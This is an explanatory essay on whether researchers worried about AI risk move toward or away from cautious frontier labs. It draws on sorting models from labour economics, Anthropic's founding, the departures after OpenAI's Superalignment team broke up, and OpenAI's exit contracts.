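# Do safety-minded researchers move toward cautious AI labs or away from them?

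## The question and what would count as evidence

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Many researchers inside and outside these companies think that advanced AI could do severe harm if people misuse it or developers lose control of it. Some of them want developers to hold back by training the next model later, releasing it to fewer customers or forbidding certain uses. Restraint means any such choice that requires the company to give something up. A cautious lab is a frontier lab that gives up more speed, revenue or releases for safety than its rivals do. People disagree about which company deserves the label.

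A common argument against restraint is that a lab that slows down will lose able researchers to a faster one, because they want to work on the most capable systems. On this view, the technology still arrives at about the same time, but less careful people build it. The opposite prediction is that if enough researchers who worry about AI risk choose employers on that basis, a lab known for restraint will draw staff away from faster rivals and lose less by holding back than its managers fear.

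Both predictions are about where people go after a company makes a costly choice, so job moves should help show which is right. The moves are hard to interpret, though, because researchers change jobs for several reasons at once, and money is a large one.

### What the labs offer, and to whom

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and judgement about which experiments should get it. Few people have had the chance to acquire that judgement, so the labs hire from the same small pool. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published the following month, top researchers weigh pay against access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, and status and ideology can matter as much as money.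 Departures damage research programmes, which depend on trust and long-standing teams.

Employees are paid in salary and equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Equity normally vests over some years, and employees who leave forfeit whatever has not yet vested. Companies have usually added a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. Under the common arrangement, the first 25% vests after a year (Walker 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop the rule, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025); Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change in the summer. The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived (Nusca 2025, *Amid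 talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The change also means that people who join a lab and dislike what they find lose less equity by leaving early.

OpenAI was set to spend about $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, in which investors buy stock from employees. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at $14 billion. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq in November, and its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly had holdings worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though individual holdings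 presumably vary widely.

Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, but once the shares vest and can be sold, employees can afford to quit. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was considering longer-than-usual lockups, the periods after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

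### Sorting as a choice rule

Economists use the word sorting for the process by which workers with different values end up at different employers. A simple rule captures it. Each worker gives every lab a score and picks the lab with the highest:

score = pay + equity + work + (*a* × *c*)

Pay is salary and bonus. Equity is the expected value of the shares the worker would earn in a year. Work is the dollar value the worker places on the lab's computing power and research problems. The last term multiplies the lab's caution, *c*, by the worker's weight on caution, *a*, which is the amount of money the worker would give up each year for one more unit of caution.

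Suppose a lab postpones a profitable release, which raises its caution by one unit and lowers each employee's expected equity by $200,000 a year (the numbers are invented). A researcher whose weight is $500,000 now scores the lab $300,000 higher than before, while a colleague whose weight is $50,000 scores it $150,000 lower. In general, if an act of restraint adds *r* units of caution and costs each employee *k* dollars, the lab becomes more attractive to everyone whose weight exceeds *k*/*r* and less attractive to everyone else. Restraint can attract some people and repel others, so the two opposed predictions may both be true, of different people.

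The rule does not determine how many researchers will move. If the first researcher works for a rival that scored $400,000 higher before the release was postponed, the postponement narrows the gap but he stays. He would change jobs if the gap had been $250,000. The net flow depends on how many people hold each weight and how close they already were to moving, which are empirical questions.

Some researchers probably give a lab's caution negative weight. They may believe that delay postpones cures for disease or hands the lead to a hostile state, and so see restraint as a fault in an employer even when the staff lose nothing by it. Others value caution so much that they would rank every frontier lab below a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. When their employer grows less careful, they may leave the industry altogether, and a count of moves between labs will not include those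 departures.

A job move is informative about how much a researcher values caution when money and caution favor different labs. Someone who goes to a more cautious lab that also pays better and has more computing power may care a great deal about caution or not at all. Someone who forfeits $1 million in unvested shares to join a more cautious lab, for work that is no more interesting, has shown that the difference in caution is worth at least that much to them.

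### The economics of mission-driven work

This way of thinking about jobs predates the AI industry. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about what their employer is trying to achieve. In the model, a worker's effort equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker places on the mission, so an employer pays a committed worker a smaller bonus and still gets more effort. When employers compete, only pairings in which employer and worker share a mission last, because a matched pair produces more together than a mismatched one and so can always find terms that leave both better off. The argument covers profit-making firms as well as charities and public services. The paper's example of such a firm is the Body Shop, the cosmetics company that campaigned against animal testing.

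The model also gives the pessimists some support. When profit-seeking firms are productive and short of workers, they bid up wages, and a mission-driven employer has to raise its own pay to keep even workers who believe in its mission. It still pays them a smaller bonus, by exactly the value they place on the mission. Besley and Ghatak also warn of "mission drift". If an employer can depart from the mission after people have joined, committed workers become harder to recruit, and those already there lose motivation. By this reasoning, a cautious lab that loosens its commitments should suffer more than a lab that never made any. The model also allows for rival missions with no ranking between them, so a lab that promises to build transformative AI first can recruit believers of its own.

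Scott Stern's 2004 study "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" provides evidence that scientists accept lower pay for work they value. Williams (2015) describes its design in *Scientific workforce*. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and looking for permanent jobs. The best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom to do science, so a plain comparison across people makes it look as if freedom raises pay. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. His main sample held 164 offers to 66 biologists who had received more than one. Among each person's offers, jobs that allowed and rewarded publishing, or let the biologist continue postdoctoral research, came with lower salaries, even when Stern excluded academic posts. The sample is small, and the method assumes that jobs with more science did not differ in other ways that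 the survey missed. Some of the biologists may also have accepted lower salaries because they expected publishing to raise their later earnings, rather than because they valued the science itself.

Sorting depends on how much researchers' preferences vary, which an average can hide. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require from firms that differed only in their publishing opportunities. The answers varied widely. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. The abler scientists wanted more money to give it up, so a firm that saves on wages by hiring those who don't mind may end up with weaker researchers. If preferences for caution followed the same pattern, a cautious lab would attract abler researchers as well as more of them, but the findings on publishing don't guarantee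 this.

Ferreira and Nikolowa (2024), in *Polarization, Purpose and Profit*, use a choice rule very close to the one above, in which each worker weighs the wage against another quality of the job. They show that when it is expensive for a firm to tailor its jobs, the firms that can do so end up with workers at the two extremes, those who care a great deal about that quality and those who hardly care. They also collect estimates of what such preferences are worth. Wages are about 9% lower in more environmentally sustainable sectors. In a field experiment, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, found that job-seekers on average value good environmental, social and governance practices at about a tenth of average wages. The preference was strongest among the highly educated and the politically liberal.

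A tenth of a wage is small compared with the equity that frontier labs grant. Differences in share value would therefore outweigh researchers' concern about AI risk if that concern were only as strong as the average applicant's concern about a firm's environmental record. Someone who thinks AI might kill a large part of humanity has a stronger motive, but we can't work out how much stronger from estimates based on ordinary labour markets.

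Aversion may work differently from attraction. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) reports that Swiss industries with a reputation for immorality pay more, and that in laboratory markets such work goes disproportionately to the people who mind it least. One of the experiments fixed the total number of jobs and let anyone who took the objectionable job reduce the harm it did, at some cost to themselves. A worker who cared only about results should have wanted that job, but the more morally concerned participants still held back. By analogy, some people who fear advanced AI will refuse to work at even the most careful frontier lab, however much good they could do there.

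### The "race to the top" in recruiting

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some "responsible or positive practice X". When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He calls the wider process a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers pushes the industry toward better practices.

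This is sorting with a second step, in which rivals respond by copying. Copying weakens the sorting, because if every lab adopts X, the labs differ less in caution and Anthropic's hiring advantage shrinks, an outcome Amodei might well count as success.

Amodei's account is weak evidence. He has an obvious interest in people believing it, and he doesn't say what share of recruits named a practice or how many candidates preferred a faster lab. He hears mainly from people who accepted an offer, and new employees have good reason to give the chief executive a high-minded explanation. The practice a recruit names need not be restraint either, since a company may be able to adopt a positive practice while giving up almost nothing. Amodei also seems to have doubts about recent arrivals, as a source told Axios that he had expressed concern about people joining for the money rather than the mission.

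### Three distinctions

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people. A safety-minded researcher is a technical or policy worker, whatever the job title, who chooses an employer largely to reduce severe AI risk. A capability researcher is someone who mainly works on making models more powerful. One person can be both, such as an engineer who trains larger models at a lab because she trusts it to handle them. But the argument against slowing down is mainly about capability researchers. A lab could fall behind if it lost three people who run its training, even if it gained a dozen who study risk. The often-quoted ratio of eight engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one moving the other way covers all engineers, whatever their motives.

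It is also hard to tell whether researchers join a lab because it is cautious or because it is successful. Anthropic was the AI company that urged caution, and around the beginning of June 2026 it also overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup, at close to $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A researcher who joined that summer could have done so for safety, shares or the best models, and the move alone would not show which. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up the field. Researchers who joined a cautious lab when it was small and had poor prospects provide better evidence, as do those who resigned from a thriving lab because it dropped a safeguard.

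What employees lose through restraint also matters. A six-week training delay, such as the one in autumn 2026, leaves an employee's equity and daily work largely intact. A pause, meaning a halt to training more capable models with no fixed early end, would cut into both, and for a capability researcher it could remove most of the reason for being at a frontier lab. In the choice rule, *c* rises, but *k* may rise much faster. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People who chose the company for its practices therefore chose an employer that intended to keep training. They accepted a certain amount of restraint and personal loss, but did not agree to a year without new models while a rival continues training.

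## The founding of Anthropic by OpenAI staff in 2021

In December 2020, Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research after nearly five years at the company. OpenAI (2020) credited him in its announcement with helping build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development.

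Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the start of 2021 with Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Others followed. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, in AI Business, reports that at least nine OpenAI employees joined the two Amodeis. A later account by the Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima carried in 2026, puts the number at "nearly a dozen".

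The group had worked on both capabilities and safety. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3 and the scaling laws. These laws describe how models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anthropic also listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems could go wrong, and early work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

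### Why they left

Some of the founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI concerned safety and commerce. To Vima reports that in 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and that Amodei thought this close to treason and considered quitting. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to disagreements over the company's direction after that deal. OpenAI launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models, in 2020.

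Amodei has since put the complaint more bluntly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the scaling laws had persuaded his group that AI would have huge economic and national security effects, and that they did not feel OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building it safely. In 2020, he had told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. He may have been tactful then, or he may be harsher now because the companies are rivals. But Waters and Kruppa reported the commercial disagreement in May 2021, when Anthropic had nothing to sell, so he did not invent it later to win customers.

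Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders also did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. To Vima describes several such conflicts. In 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him. In another dispute, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. When the executive he named as his source said she knew nothing about it, he denied having named her.

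Amodei took more than 200 pages of notes while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Sutskever, alleged repeated deception. Notes from the period are better evidence of Amodei's motives than interviews given years later, though they give only his side. Some of the disputes had little to do with safety. Amodei felt he received too little credit, was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project.

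The founders also wanted to run their own research programme, which was the reason they stressed in their early interviews. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei described the company as a "focused research bet" by a small group who agreed about AI research and safety. The bet was to train large models and do safety research on them. Her brother Dario said they had already been doing this inside OpenAI, but wanted an organization that made all its strategic decisions around it.

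These reasons are hard to separate. When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither condition would have slowed training or delayed a product, but someone who distrusted the chief executive might well have seen direct access to the board as the only way to protect safety. In his last weeks, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so he wanted some commerce, but less than OpenAI had.

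### Joining a company with no product

The founders left senior jobs at a leading lab backed by Microsoft. Their new company had no product or revenue, and its shares might never be worth anything. It is unclear how much OpenAI equity they forfeited. In the choice rule, pay and equity gave them little reason to move, and Anthropic had no reputation yet. Their views about how to build AI therefore have to explain more of the decision than they would for someone who joined in 2026. This makes the founding the clearest case for the claim that concern about safety draws people away from a less careful lab.

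The founding is still not clean evidence of safety motives, because founders receive large stakes and control that ordinary employees do not. The people who had built GPT-3 could also expect investors to be interested. In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million, a record according to Waters and Kruppa. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, joined by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt. The early employees who were not founders provide better evidence, since they took much of the risk without getting control.

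That risk shrank quickly. In 2022, Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. The company had around 40 staff at the time, so it had raised about $17.6 million per employee in total. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all known for funding work on AI risk or causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Shared values therefore helped attract capital as well as staff, and the capital made joining less of a sacrifice.

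Nolan reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The company was small enough for personal acquaintance to matter a great deal. In March 2022 it had about 35 people, and Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that most of the staff had worked together before. She also said applicants liked that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with some legal protection if it puts its stated mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

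Anthropic could not find enough engineers. Daniela Amodei called the company "very bottle-necked on engineering talent" and invited applications from software engineers who had never worked on machine learning. Most growing technology companies have trouble hiring engineers, so the shortage does not show that engineers were avoiding a cautious lab. But Anthropic's good reputation among people worried about AI did not attract all the staff it needed to train large models.

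Safety-minded researchers moved in both directions. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (Kokotajlo, 2020) started a discussion of the departures on the forum LessWrong, where a later comment estimated that about 90% of the people discussed had founded or joined Anthropic. But around the same time, Jan Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend. A researcher could share the founders' worries and still think OpenAI was a good place to work on them.

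### The founders as scaling researchers

The founders had done as much as almost anyone to make models more powerful, which is the main objection to treating the founding as a victory for restraint. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020, was led by Kaplan and McCandlish, and Brown and Dario Amodei were co-authors. Brown was also first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), that Amodei argued for scaling up the language models as fast as possible while holding back their release. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

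The founders took this view with them to Anthropic. In its first funding announcement, the company promised "more capable, general, and reliable" systems. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Daniela Amodei described capabilities research as central, with safety research organized around it. Her brother argued that some dangers can only be studied in large models, because abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. He said a model with five billion parameters always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, researchers who work only on small models will not detect them in advance.

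Critics answer that the split turned one frontier lab into two, each with its own investors, computing power and reasons to release products first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, which are not evidence of what Anthropic caused, but his remark shows how far parts of the community that once staffed the company have turned against it. In 2022, Amodei said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" and should work with models "reasonably close to state of the art", but by 2026 it was one of the companies setting the pace.

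Amodei's defence starts from the premise that many organizations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it. A careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" in recruiting, publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and tell the public about dangers. Amodei writes that Anthropic could this way make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist.

Dario Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic paid for interpretability research for about four years when it had no commercial value, and published the results. He said the company also delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, partly because it did not want to start a race. Anthropic was also the first lab to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities,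 and he said that other companies followed within months.

Anthropic showed real restraint in delaying Claude, and Amodei believes that the delay had a commercial cost. The delay did not prevent a race, because ChatGPT started one anyway. The spread of scaling policies is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, although the British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies at the time, and a company can publish such a policy without slowing its training. Anthropic and OpenAI have affected each other ever since the split, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic as a rival. This limits what can be learned from what Amodei has called "almost a side-by-side experiment" between two ways of running a lab. Anthropic may have made the industry both more careful and faster.

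The split is also relevant to the fear that a lab will fall behind if it loses its best people. OpenAI lost much of the team behind GPT-3 and still launched ChatGPT less than two years later. The departures hurt OpenAI more in the long run, because the people who left built a competitor that was worth more than OpenAI by mid-2026. OpenAI was becoming more commercial when they left, not slowing down.

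The first employees joined Anthropic before it had held back any model or given up any revenue, so their move does not show that restraint attracted them. They were relying on a promise about how the company would behave, made by people many of them already knew and trusted. The episode is good evidence that safety-minded researchers will leave a lab whose leaders they distrust if colleagues who share their values offer them an alternative. It is much weaker evidence that they would join a lab because it had stopped training, since Anthropic offered them the chance to train frontier models themselves.

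All seven founders were still at the company in October 2026, according to Gerut's *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) described them as its leaders in late November, after the stock market listing. That is remarkable for a group of that size, especially as other employees have since resigned over safety. But by then the founders also had strong reasons besides safety to stay. Before the listing, Gerut estimated that each held shares worth $21 billion to $30 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens the financial motive, though the pledges are not legally binding. Each also has one vote in the body that controls the shareholder vote, an arrangement designed to keep the founders in control even if they give their wealth away.

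## The break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 and where its members went

When a second group of safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, some took jobs at Anthropic. Others joined non-profits, founded companies or worked alone. The first group had started Anthropic three years earlier. By 2024 it was an established rival with billions of dollars from investors, so researchers who were unhappy at OpenAI could move there without having to start a company.

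### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Developers were training models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that this would stop working once people could no longer supervise the models reliably. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To test their methods, the researchers would deliberately train models with bad aims and check whether the methods caught them.

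OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years. In the same announcement, it invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields and apply for jobs. The promise gave them some reason to expect the resources they needed.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got anything close to 20%. When it asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, senior executives routinely refused. According to one of these people, OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year. This vagueness makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but the researchers clearly expected more computing power than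 they got.

Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

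Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, which had lasted ten months, and moving them to other jobs in the company.

### Leike, Schulman and the people who followed

Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, where his new team would work on much the same problems.

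Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a sign that a company's safety record might matter more in the competition for staff. It helps the argument that the two jobs were almost identical, so in the choice rule, the value Leike placed on the work itself can't have changed much, except that he expected to be able to do more of it. But part of his complaint was that OpenAI had given his research too few resources, and Anthropic could fix that without delaying a model or turning away a customer. His move is good evidence that researchers favour a lab that supports safety research, but it is harder to tell from his case whether they favour one that slows down.

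John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment after Leike left. In August 2024 he followed Leike to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost two heads of alignment in three months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* quoted him as saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for it, which had been Leike's main complaint.

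Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 were left. Kokotajlo, who had started the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's departure in 2020, had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up".

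This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams and were still doing similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no figure. Knowing how many people left other parts of the company in the same months would also help. Still, losing nearly half of a specialist group in well under a year is a large loss.

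### Who left and where they went

The table lists thirteen people with safety or safety-policy jobs who resigned from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2026, followed by two whom the company dismissed. The last column gives each person's first known step after OpenAI. Any later moves included there are marked as such.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI | Independent; testified to the US Senate |
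| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly | Non-profit (AI Futures Project) |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May 2024 | Wanted to pursue a personally meaningful project | New company (Safe Superintelligence) |
| Jan Leike, Superalignment co-lead | May 2024 | Safety came second to products; too little computing power | Anthropic |
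| John Schulman, head of alignment science | August 2024 | More focus on alignment and hands-on work | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | More freedom to publish and independence from the industry | Independent; later founded a non-profit |
| Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety | November 2024 | Wanted to try something new | New company (Thinking Machines) |
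| Steven Adler, safety researcher | November 2024 | None at the time; later said the pace of AI terrified him | Independent research and writing |
| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | November 2024 | Could pursue safe AGI better outside after her team closed | Non-profit (Eleos AI) |
| Andrea Vallone, head of model policy research | End of 2025 | None given publicly | Anthropic |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | July 2026 | None known; left after a reorganisation | Not known |
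| Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | July 2026 | No specific reason; the mission no longer required a frontier lab | Not known |
| David Robinson, author of launch safety reports | October 2026 | AI companies are not careful enough | Not known |
| **Dismissed:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher | April 2024 | OpenAI alleged a leak, which he disputed | Founded an investment fund |
| **Dismissed:** Pavel Izmailov, researcher | April 2024 | OpenAI alleged a leak | Later at Anthropic |

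Of the thirteen who resigned, five turned to independent or non-profit work, three joined Anthropic and two helped to start companies. It is not known what the other three did next. None is known to have gone into government. This count excludes the two dismissals because OpenAI made the decision. It excludes OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, which came during a staff campaign for slower development, for the same reason.

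The table lists people who were senior enough to make the news or who chose to speak, so it is likely to over-represent those who left the industry to criticise it and under-represent those who changed jobs quietly. Besides Schulman, Goldman's article named seven less prominent researchers who had left, and at least four of them (Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and Jonathan Uesato) also went to Anthropic. Adding those four would bring Anthropic's total to seven out of seventeen, ahead of independent and non-profit work. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, also mentions several former OpenAI staff who had moved to Anthropic by July 2026.

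Even on the longer list, fewer than half of the people who left went to Anthropic. Brundage and Achiam both gave reasons for working outside the frontier labs. OpenAI lost them, but their departures don't help a cautious lab keep up with its rivals.

The kind of work people did seems to explain much of where they went. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Campbell and Adler worked mainly on policy, forecasting or evaluation, much of which a person can do at a small institute. Leike, Schulman and the four quieter researchers ran experiments on large models, and very few employers can provide the computing power for that. Sutskever and Weng also did technical work, but they were well enough known to attract their own investors. A safety researcher who needs a frontier model and no longer wants to work at OpenAI has few options, and Anthropic's caution is only one reason to go there.

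On the other hand, none of the ten people whose next step is known went straight to Google, Meta or xAI, which also had computing power and money. Ten is a small number, and friendships may explain some of the moves, since Leike's former colleagues could work with him again at Anthropic. But if the leavers had not cared how careful an employer was, at least one or two would probably have gone to one of those three companies.

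### People who moved again

Schulman left Anthropic after about five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that he was going to the company later named Thinking Machines, founded by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company had announced no product or clear direction, and Schulman's reasons for leaving Anthropic were unclear. According to Kahn's sources, Murati was among the executives involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Schulman's move therefore suggests that working for the most cautious lab was not his top priority.

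If we counted moves only through 2024, Schulman would be a safety researcher who left a faster lab for a cautious one, but if we started in 2025, he would be one who left the cautious lab. Caution may have had little to do with either move, and he may just have wanted to work with former colleagues at a small company.

Lilian Weng ran safety systems at OpenAI before helping to found Thinking Machines. In July 2026 she stepped down from Thinking Machines because of stress and illness, and within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems (Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Many people who worry about AI consider this one of the most dangerous lines of research. Weng may think it needs someone with a background in safety, or she may have found the research too interesting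 to pass up.

Moves like these are common across the industry, not only among safety staff. Barret Zoph left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in late 2024, returned in early 2026 to run enterprise sales and left again five months later, according to Fortune (2026). A single move shows which available offer a person preferred at the time. It is weak evidence of how that person would react if an employer held back a model, unless the employer had just done so.

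### The terms that kept leavers quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts also distorted the public record of why people left. The contracts included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI could take back vested equity from anyone who broke this promise or acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees who refused to sign were told that they would lose their equity too.

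These terms were much harsher than ordinary vesting rules, because vested shares are pay for work already done. Someone who had been at OpenAI for several years could hold vested shares worth more than everything else they owned, and under the clause they could lose those shares for criticizing the company. Several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although by his own account the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused so that he could speak freely, and he did not have a job lined up with a more cautious employer.

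After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing its exit paperwork. Within a week the company told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, unless it had also promised not to disparage them.

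The change affects how credible the leavers' statements are. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, but the old terms were still in force, so nobody can tell how much of that he believed. Schulman's praise for OpenAI's support for alignment is more credible because it came three months after the company withdrew those terms. Former staff still have reasons to be polite. Many keep shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and most will want to work with old colleagues again. Complaints from people who risked losing money by complaining are therefore more informative than warm farewells.

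### From Superalignment to Mission Alignment

In September 2024, after the Superalignment team broke up, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Joshua Achiam, who had joined the company as an intern in 2017, led the team. In October, when Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

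That team lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work in their new roles. But *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Achiam's new post as largely nominal and says he no longer had the power to review products before launch.

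Achiam announced in July 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no specific reason and said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time. He thought it was possible to pursue the mission outside the frontier labs now that the whole world knew what AI could do. Colleagues had seen him as a defender of OpenAI's original purpose, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

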